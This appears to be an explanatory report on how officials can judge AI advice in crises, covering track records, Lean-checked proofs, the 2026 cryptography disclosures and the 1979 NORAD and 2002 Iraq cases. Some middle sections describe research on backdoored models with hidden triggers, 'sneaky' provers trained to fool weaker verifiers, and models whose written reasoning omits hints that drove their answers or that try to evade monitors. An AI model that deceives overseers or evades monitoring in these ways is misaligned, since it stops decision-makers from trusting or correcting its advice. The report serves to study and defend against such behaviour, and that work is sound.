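People commonly ask for a gap of two standard errors before ruling out luck. Two standard errors are 2 × 0.4/√n, which equals the expected gap of 0.1 when n is 64.

Even 64 cases may not be enough. To pass, the system needs at least 58 right answers, and a system that is right 90% of the time has only a 54% chance of doing that. For an 80% chance, the ministry would need about 110 cases. If the ministry must also estimate the adviser's hit rate, it needs about 100 cases each from the system and the adviser just for the expected gap between them to reach two standard errors. Smaller differences take far more cases. For example, distinguishing 85% accuracy from 80% takes 256.

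The cases must also be independent. The 103 three-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison came from at most eleven storms, and a model that misjudges a storm will probably misjudge it again six hours later. If ten storms supply ten forecasts each, and errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 forecasts carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Results from two seasons and several ocean basins therefore make a much stronger case for DeepMind's model than any single column of the table. The eastern Pacific alone had 20 named storms in 2026, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026).

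Few kinds of crisis supply that many cases. A government that faces four similar emergencies a year would need 16 years to collect 64, and would have replaced the AI system many times by then. A short record can be too imprecise to settle whether to act before checking. If the minister's system has been right about 13 of 16 contaminations, its hit rate is 81%, give or take about 20 percentage points. In the heparin example, acting at once is a serious mistake if the true rate is at the bottom of that range, but if it is at the top, even an instant laboratory test isn't worth having.

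Governments can often collect more cases from minor versions of a crisis. Hospitals report many suspected contaminations that never reach a minister, and laboratories eventually confirm or rule out most of them. Customs officers open containers every day, so an intelligence agency could have a chatbot infer what they hold from the manifests and compare its answers with what the officers find. Special Operations Command Pacific might have learned from even a few weeks of these comparisons how often such inferences were wrong.

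### Shulman's case for trusting a proven model elsewhere

The hardest questions in a crisis may have no smaller version on which to test a model. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, has argued in an interview that AI could help with those too. Many of the most important questions that governments face rest on subjective judgement, with no agreed way to tell who is right, so leaders have wide discretion and nobody can easily show that they behaved irresponsibly. If tests and research into how models work internally could show that certain models have better judgement than any person and give honest advice, people would have reason to accept those models' best guesses on questions that nobody can settle directly. Once experience had shown that following the advice was wise, leaders who ignored it would look negligent.

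Shulman illustrates this with the COVID-19 pandemic. A trusted AI adviser could have told politicians that spending far more on vaccines before the trials had finished would save lives and money. It could also have protected them politically, because voters would have known the decision followed the best available estimate.

The argument extends Goldman's case for track records from answers people can check to answers they can't. People already reason this way when they promote an official to a different job because of good work in the current one. The inference is reasonable if the same ability produces both kinds of answer, for example if a model forecasts elections well because it weighs evidence well, but not if the model does well for some narrower reason.

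### Whether a record transfers to a new crisis

A forecasting system can do well on one question and badly on another about the same storms. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting hurricane tracks. Its intensity forecasts, Lowry reports, were worse than simple climatology because they vastly underestimated how strong storms would become. The developers knew what to correct because somebody had scored intensity separately, and they have since found a correction that reduced the error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 season.

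An average score can also hide poor performance in crises, which tend to be unusual cases. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and 50% of the time on crisis questions, which make up a tenth of the total. Its overall record is 90.5%, and a minister who relied on that figure in a crisis would badly overestimate the system's accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung sharply towards the view that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The paper argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market, but nobody ran such a system at the time, and this is a single example chosen by a competitor. Isaias is evidence in the other direction, because the AI models did best on that storm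 and the conventional models forecast it badly.

The natural remedy is to keep a separate score for unusual cases, as the hurricane centre does for storms that strengthen rapidly. Such cases are rare, so the score will be uncertain. An official can also ask the system for short-range predictions about the crisis in progress. If the heparin analysis is right, the system should be able to predict which hospitals will report deaths overnight. By morning the minister would have a small record on the question she faces, but she would have had to delay her decision to get it.

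A forecast alone also doesn't settle what to do. If a hurricane has a 70% chance of hitting a town, the decision to evacuate still depends on how much harm an unnecessary evacuation would do and who would bear it. A good Brier score supports the system's probability estimate, but it doesn't measure the losses and gains that the minister should weigh. She can take the probability from the system and judge for herself how much those losses and gains matter. Shulman's pandemic adviser partly fits this division of work, because it pursues aims that politicians already have, such as getting a vaccine sooner.

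That reply works only if the adviser knows what each option would cause, and forecasting tournaments rarely score causal claims. Alexander distinguishes an ordinary question, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, from a conditional one, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He regards the second kind as an open problem for AI forecasting. Only one of the two futures happens, so nobody can observe the difference between them. If the system predicts that a recall will stop the deaths, and they stop after a recall, they might have stopped without it.

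Randomised trials partly solve this problem. Researchers could score a model's causal claims about medicines, school programmes or cash grants by asking it to predict the results of trials that have finished but not yet been published. But no one will run randomised trials of blockades or missile strikes, so for the options that matter most in a military crisis, officials will have to rely on the model's record in distant fields or on its reasoning.

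A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Shulman himself warns that somebody could train a model to act normally until it encountered a secret trigger, and that current methods cannot reliably rule this out. A track record of any length would then be misleading, because the trigger would never have appeared in it. A more ordinary version of the problem arises when a developer tunes a system to the kinds of questions on a well-known benchmark.

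The hurricane centre scores the forecasts that the model produces for actual storms. This works well against developers who tune a model to pass a test, because there is no separate test to prepare for. A ministry could do the same by saving every answer the model gives in real use and scoring it once the truth is known. This would not expose a hidden trigger that somebody had planted to change the model's answers only in a war. Testers would have to look for that inside the model or in how its developers built it.

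Scoring a model on past events hidden from it would supply many more cases, including old crises. Testers give the model only documents from before a chosen date and ask what happened next. But a current model's training data covers most famous crises. Testers can use events from after its training ended, though those may cover only a few months. They can also train a model on older text alone, but this produces a different model from the one in use. Testers may also favour questions that seem important only in hindsight.

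Private records avoid much of this trouble. A health ministry holds years of hospital data, most of it never made public, on clusters of deaths whose causes laboratories later identified. It could test the heparin system on a hundred of those clusters, with the later findings removed, and include many in which the drug was uncontaminated. Intelligence agencies have similar archives, but their old assessments may be less useful because an agency often never learned whether it was right.

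In the meantime, an official who doubts that a track record applies to the current case can lower p. Suppose the heparin system has been right 90% of the time on past contaminations, but the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that this case is so different that the system is no better than a coin toss. Her estimate should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.78 raises the longest delay worth accepting from 3.9 hours to about 11, so she should now wait for the laboratory's six-hour test.

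Human advisers' past successes should be discounted too, because they also came from other situations and usually nobody kept score. If an AI system has matched expert forecasters on hundreds of questions and the minister's usual adviser has no record, doubt about whether the system's accuracy will carry over to the current crisis is a reason to ask both what their answers are based on, not to prefer the adviser's probability.

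## Reasoning written so that others can check it

An official who doubts that a track record applies to the current case can examine the adviser's reasoning instead. This works best in mathematics, where readers can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that one such program, Lean, requires every step, including those a human author would skip as obvious.

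Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Anthropic's AI-generated proof in Lean runs to 13 million lines, which nobody could read before a deadline. The final statement, which Asher (2026) quotes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, takes up only a few lines. A mathematician can be sure of the theorem without reading the whole proof, by reading those lines and seeing Lean accept the rest. Asher found that some intermediate results differ from the papers they follow, but these differences don't weaken the conclusion.

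### What Lean leaves to a human reader

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

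OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, on a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code instead proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

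Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom Math's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician behind the Xena post had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

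Even the mechanical part takes preparation. The same mathematician's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. A ministry that hopes to rely on such proofs in a crisis would need to arrange for a powerful enough computer and a mathematician in advance.

Most crisis analysis also depends on facts that no proof can supply. In the heparin case, Lean could confirm that a calculation tracing the problem from hospital records to the factory contained no mistakes, but not that nurses had written down the right batch numbers.

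### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Officials may have to take even a mathematical finding on trust if its discoverers keep the mathematics secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

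The first public warning came three days before that statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was because the week's messages seemed mixed.

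Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use, but posed no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. It is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. If the NCSC was passing on an American judgement, its confirmation added little to that judgement.

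Experts outside government had almost nothing to examine. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite said someone might have found a new attack on the mathematics behind current encryption, a way to attack it with a smaller quantum computer, or a better method of correcting quantum computers' errors. He said that no public information favoured any of these explanations, and that the first would be fairly serious if the attack was efficient on ordinary computers. The companies' statement placed the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", which makes the third explanation unlikely but is consistent with either of the other two.

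The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Officials without access to the classified material therefore had to trust that the weaknesses were real, that nobody could exploit them yet and that the new post-quantum standards did not share them. They had some indirect evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies are moving their systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. The companies would have little reason to take on that expense if they doubted their findings, but they also gain from news that their models can do what cryptographers could not.

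Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had been more open with another set of results, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. It gave them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current standards, the new attack would take far more computation than attacks already known. Anyone who doubted that could read the papers. But reasoning that others can read may still take time to assess. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expected that it would take "weeks or months" to sort out what the results meant for the standards.

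### Checking an attack without seeing the method

The companies might have been able to prove their secret findings without publishing them, depending on the kind of attack they had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the two attacks differ in how other people can check them. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers set as a challenge, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations, too many to run, so experts have to check the analysis on paper.

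If the discoverers of an attack can run it, they can show that it works without revealing how. A sceptic can send them an encrypted message and see whether they return the contents. A public test would reveal which algorithm was weak, but the companies could have carried one out privately for an allied government. If the attack exists only on paper, as the assurances about immediate threats might suggest, the allied government's mathematicians would have to read it to check it.

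Fortunately, the recommended action did not depend heavily on the finding. The US and British governments already planned to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by about 2030, so acting on a false alarm would mostly have meant spending the money sooner. But people who change encryption in a hurry make mistakes. CIRG also recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A well-designed hybrid stays secure as long as one of its parts does, so it protects users before anyone knows which part is weak.

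### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Most analysis for leaders is in prose, which no program can check the way Lean checks a proof. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a less capable reader could judge. They began from the finding that training a model only to get right answers can make its written solutions harder to follow.

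Their method is a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a smaller "verifier", which predicts whether each one is correct. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that it accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process. The sneaky prover is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the helpful prover might learn to get solutions accepted by using a confident style instead of clear steps.

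The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only software had checked the solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A developer would release only the helpful model, but the same training can also produce a model whose mistakes are unusually hard for a hurried reader to spot. Officials would have to trust the developer to tell them which kind they had.

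The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to give correct answers. A government might accept that loss in exchange for more legible reasoning if someone will check the work, but there is little point if nobody has time to read it.

Later research has let the verifier ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compared several forms of exchange between a weak verifier and stronger provers, an approach related to debate between models. It tested them on a graph puzzle and on judging whether computer code was correct. Both tasks have known answers, as school mathematics does, so the researchers could reward the right behaviour. Nobody has a large set of strategic assessments with agreed answers to train on, and it is uncertain whether clear writing learned in mathematics would carry over to such assessments.

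### Stated reasons that leave out the real ones

A clear argument may still leave out what led the model to its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models mentioned it less often on harder questions.

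In this experiment, the reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer analysis is no more likely to be candid than a shorter one.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. It tested models by asking whether one thing was larger, earlier or longer than another, then asking again with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are now out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the method is still useful because an aide can reverse a question in a minute.

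Written reasoning is more revealing when the model cannot do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that on such tasks models had difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor that read their reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything about it, but it probably could not plan a naval evacuation without writing out its reasoning. This is a reason to expect written reasoning to reveal more about a model's long calculations than about its general leaning for or against a conclusion.

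Omitted reasons matter only when the reader cannot check the argument directly. It doesn't matter if a mathematician found a proof by luck and tidied it up afterwards, because the proof still works. But an official who relies on a model's judgement about a foreign leader's intentions wants to know what influenced that judgement. The official's own request is one likely influence, since "Assess the evidence that our neighbour is preparing to attack" contains a hint much like the professor's. Staff can test for this by submitting the same evidence with a neutral question, and again with a question that suggests the opposite. If the conclusion changes with the wording, they should give it little weight, however good the reasons look.

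Human advisers' explanations have the same weakness. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. The AI system is easier to test in this respect, because staff can erase its memory of the first question and ask again with different wording, which they can't do with a colleague.

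### When an explanation helps the reader

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. For example, a person may need several minutes to solve a maze, but if the AI draws its route, they can see at once whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation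 made checking much easier than solving, but they made little difference when the maze was easy.

By this standard, an explanation that lists the factors a model considered is little use, even if the list is accurate. Knowing that a model weighed troop movements and public speeches doesn't help an official find out whether an attack is coming. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. This seriously limits legible reasoning as a remedy, because these tasks include many that leaders face.

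Source material can protect people from an AI's mistakes better than the AI's explanations can. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), people judged factual claims with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanations even when these were wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but didn't make them reliably more accurate than the passages did.

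Citations help only readers who open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

An aide can check a random sample of citations instead of opening every one. Suppose an assessment has 40 citations, and four of them don't support the text. Checking five gives a 43% chance of finding at least one bad citation, and checking ten raises the chance to 70%. Ten checks might take 20 minutes if each citation leads to an exact paragraph, but they could take all day if each leads to a 300-page document. A ministry can require exact references when it buys the system, which would make checking easier in the sense that Fok and Weld mean.

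A system can also help by saying where it is unsure. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) cites an experiment in which intelligence analysts interpreted stated uncertainty inconsistently, whether it was expressed in words or graphics. The review suggests that readers do better when a system also explains why it is unsure. For example, an aide who reads "70% likely, but the main evidence is a single intercepted message" knows to check that message first, which the aide couldn't learn from "70% likely" alone.

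### One assessment sorted by checking time

Suppose a defence minister receives an AI assessment in the evening and must decide by morning whether to send two frigates to a disputed island. The assessment gives an 84% chance that a neighbouring state will land troops there within two weeks. The table sorts the assessment's claims by how long each would take to check.

| Claim | How to check it | Time needed |
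|---|---|---|
| Eleven landing ships left port yesterday | Open the satellite image, read its date and count the ships | Minutes |
| The ships can carry 4,000 troops | Add up their published capacities | Minutes |
| The neighbour has announced no exercise | Read its navy's public notices | Minutes |
| An intercepted message orders blood supplies for the fleet | Read the original message | Minutes |
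| Crews have loaded the blood supplies | Find a second source at the port | Two or three days |
| The fleet could supply the island through the winter | Have naval supply specialists work it out | Several days |
| The neighbour's president will order the landing | Wait | Not before the outcome |
| Two frigates would deter the landing | Send them or don't, but nobody will see the alternative | Possibly never |

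Four of the eight claims take only minutes to check, so two aides could finish them before dinner. They might find a serious mistake, such as an image from last year. But if all four hold up, the minister should be careful how much that reassures her, because the claims don't count equally towards the 84%.

Suppose a landing follows one time in ten when this many ships put to sea. The neighbour gives no notice before 90% of landings and before 30% of exercises, so its silence triples the odds of a landing and raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Crews load blood supplies before 80% of landings but only 5% of exercises. If they have loaded blood now, and the two signs are independent, the odds rise by a further factor of 16 and the probability reaches 84%.

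Nearly all the alarm therefore comes from the message about blood supplies, which nobody can confirm by morning. If the message is false or means something else, it isn't evidence either way, and the probability of a landing falls back to 25%. A minister who thinks there is a 60% chance that the message is right should put that probability at about 60%. She can then weigh it against the harm the frigates might do if they provoke the neighbour.

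An aide can still check the claim about blood supplies that evening by reading the original message to see whether it mentions blood at all. That step might have stopped the false report on the Chinese ship. The aide could also delete the message from the file and run the analysis again. If the figure is still 84%, the message probably didn't produce it, even if the written reasoning cites it. But when several reports repeat the same information, deleting only one may not change the figure, so the aide should delete all of them together.

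Intelligence agencies' analytic standards ask human analysts to separate evidence from judgement. An AI system could also state, beside each claim, how long it would take to check and how much the overall probability would fall without it. Staff could spot-check those figures by rerunning the analysis. They would then know to spend the evening checking the intercepted message, and to request a second source at the port even though the answer will arrive after the frigates have sailed.

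## Two checks before AI, on the 1979 missile alarm and the 2002 Iraq estimate

People had to check urgent analysis long before AI could write it. On 9 November 1979, US officers had minutes to decide whether the Soviet Union had launched a nuclear attack, and they correctly decided it had not. In 2002, US intelligence agencies took three weeks to assess Iraq's weapons programmes, and the government had months to question the result, which was badly wrong.

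The officers in 1979 had a second source, separate evidence of whether missiles had been launched. In 2002 those who doubted the Iraq estimate mostly offered second opinions, other experts' judgements of much the same evidence.

### Six minutes on 9 November 1979

The alarm began at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that watches for attacks on North America. Its computers collected data from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts. That day they put a simulated Soviet attack on the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for testing the computers had somehow passed the simulation to the live displays. Engineers could not reproduce the fault.

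The same attack appeared on displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning therefore didn't look like a local glitch. But every display took the warning from NORAD's computers, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real.

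*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), puts the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy the command posts. A president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by the former White House aide Robert Gates.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), White House military aide Odom forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter how officers had resolved the alarm. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who had direct lines to some of the sensors, noticed signs incompatible with a real mass attack. The satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles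 from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

Officers held an emergency conference and judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because that figure includes the time up to NORAD's formal assessment.

A rough calculation shows why the sensor data was enough to dismiss the warning. Suppose an officer thought the warning had a 50% chance of being real, and that the satellites would miss an attack of that size one time in 1,000. If the satellites almost never raise an alarm when there is no attack, the fact that they detected nothing cuts the probability of an attack to about 0.1%. The radars also detected nothing, which cuts it further. Radars track solid objects instead of heat, so a problem that kept the satellites from detecting missiles would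 be unlikely to affect the radars too.

The officers also had practice. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every five days. Few people who receive AI analysis get to check it against what actually happened that often.

While officers checked, the military launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown's memo contradicts this. The memo is probably the better evidence because it was classified and dates from the same month, although Brown was defending his own department.

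### The false alarms of 1980

Brown assured Carter that new rules on test computers had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on two consecutive days the following March, once because an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately. The military later moved testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

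That June, a faulty chip replaced some zeros in NORAD's messages with twos, so screens elsewhere showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Strategic Air Command told bomber crews to start their engines. Officers soon recognised the error because the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts.

Two of those clues would have been much weaker in November 1979, because the false data came from a planned attack scenario and reached several command posts. A mistaken AI analysis is likely to resemble that alarm more than the faulty chip's random numbers, because a language model can produce a coherent account and a network can send it to everyone. In that case, only separate evidence is likely to expose the mistake.

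Strategic Air Command's duty officer had always been able to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, and after June the command told the officer to do so, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

Even so, the officers had some luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a false alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the satellites would have detected a real launch, making their evidence harder to interpret. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

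### Three weeks on Iraq in 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. On 9 September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war, senators began asking for one on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had started work by 12 September, held one all-day meeting to agree the text on 25 September and printed it on 1 October. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), an estimate typically takes three to six months. The managers skipped the usual panel of outside experts, which one manager later said would have been an "amen chorus".

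The committee found that most of the major key judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that almost all the agencies' prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons were wrong.

In *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the same report, the Senate Intelligence Committee decided that the short deadline had not caused the estimate's fundamental flaws. Many analysts said more time would not have changed their main conclusions. This is plausible, since the agencies had copied much of the text from papers they had already written. But an Energy Department analyst said that much of the usual scientific debate never happened, and a State Department analyst who disagreed with a judgement about drones did not join the Air Force's dissent,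 probably because of the rush.

### How analysts misread a second source

The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came mostly from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, and US agencies had no direct access to him except for one meeting with an American intelligence official before the war. Curveball arrived at that meeting with a terrible hangover. The official later learned that Curveball's handlers were trying to establish whether he was who he said he was. On 4 February 2003 the official sent a written warning to a CIA manager. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN the next day.

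The estimate also cited other sources, but they added little. One was an Iraqi defector who had described mobile research laboratories, not factories. The estimate used his information even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that some of it was "pure fabrication".

Analysts also had satellite images, which should have been a proper second source. They saw no mobile factories, but they found buildings at the places Curveball had named and took this as corroboration. Anyone who knew those places could have described the buildings, whether or not they held weapons, so finding them was hardly evidence for his story.

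In the estimate, analysts suggested that Iraq had probably moved the factories. That was possible, but it meant that an image showing no factory no longer counted against the claim. In 1979, nobody could explain away the fact that satellites had detected no launch in the same way, because a mass missile launch produces heat that an attacker can't hide.

### What the dissenters caught

Several agencies recorded their disagreements in the estimate. The State Department's analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department thought Iraq had, but rejected an important piece of evidence, Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Energy and State thought they were probably for something else, such as artillery rockets.

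| Judgement in the estimate | What the agencies actually had | What could have exposed the weakness | Who raised it before the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has mobile factories for biological weapons | Reports mostly from Curveball | A second source, such as inspectors at the sites | The official who had met him, but not in the estimate |
| The aluminium tubes are for enriching uranium | Evidence that Iraq was trying to buy them | A second opinion from centrifuge engineers | Energy and State, in written dissents |
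| Small drones are probably for biological attacks | Evidence of drones, but no report of that purpose | A second opinion from aircraft specialists | The Air Force, in a footnote |
| A renovated vaccine plant may be part of a weapons programme | Signs of building work | A second source, such as records of animal disease | US officials knew of an outbreak by 1999, but the authors left it out |

A second opinion was the right check for the tubes and the drones. The objects were real, but analysts drew the wrong conclusions from them, and the specialists who knew most about each subject caught the mistake. Second opinions protected much less well against Curveball's false reports, because an expert can read a false report carefully and still believe it.

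Ten experts who all read a misleading file perfectly will all reach the same wrong conclusion, as with the copied alarm in the heparin example. An independent second source as reliable as the file could contradict it, which would cancel the file's weight as evidence.

### Why the dissents changed so little

Congress authorised the war within ten days of receiving the estimate. Holman reported for PBS that most members had reviewed evidence from it before they voted, but few seem to have read the whole text. In 2004 The Washington Post, citing congressional aides who kept the classified copies, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

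A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many readers stop at the key judgements. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, those pages used stronger language than the rest. They stated that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, and CIA analysts later said that "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate.

Poor reading habits can't be the whole explanation, because the State Department's main dissent appeared with the key judgements. A legislator who saw it still had to choose between groups of experts without being able to evaluate their arguments. Counting agencies would have favoured the majority, while giving more weight to relevant expertise would have favoured the Energy Department on the tubes, since it runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Some legislators probably also had political reasons to vote as they did, regardless of the dissents.

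UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002, providing a second source before the invasion in March 2003. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that their assessment was generally accurate. Inspectors can rarely prove that a large country has no hidden weapons, so they could not have settled the question in minutes, as the satellites did in 1979. But they could visit suspected sites, and the United States could have given them more time, since the deadline was largely its own choice.

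### Directive 203

Congress called for common analytic standards in 2004, and the Director of National Intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from judgement, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier assessments. A 2015 revision assigned probability ranges to terms such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%.

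Under these rules, the Iraq estimate would have had to state how heavily it relied on a man whom US agencies could not question. It would also have had to explain why it abandoned the agencies' earlier, more cautious assessments, which the Carnegie Endowment considers generally accurate.

There is little public evidence that the directive has made analysis more accurate. Reviewers can check whether a report meets the standards, but the Senate Intelligence Committee observed that an analyst can work meticulously and still be completely wrong. Even compliance is hard to judge. In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found that individual raters scored practice reports unreliably against the directive's criteria, and recommended using at least three raters for each report.

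A better test would score judgements from before and after 2007 against what happened, as the hurricane centre does with its forecasts. Even then, other reforms from the same years would make the directive's effect hard to isolate. The false report on the Chinese ship reached commanders 19 years after the directive, though it is unclear whether the directive covered that report.

### What AI would change

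Much of the 1979 problem would be the same with AI. The alarm was already a computer error, missiles would take just as long to arrive, and officers would still need sensors that the error had not affected. The main new danger is that an AI system could merge satellite, radar and other data into a single assessment and replace the separate displays that officers compared. Researchers found that British national security officials trust AI more on events than on causes, and the danger would be greater if officials elsewhere do too.

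AI could also make the comparison faster. A program could have flagged within a second or so that the sensors had detected none of the launches on NORAD's display. It would have needed data directly from the sensors, because a program that read only the display would have received the same simulated attack as everyone else.

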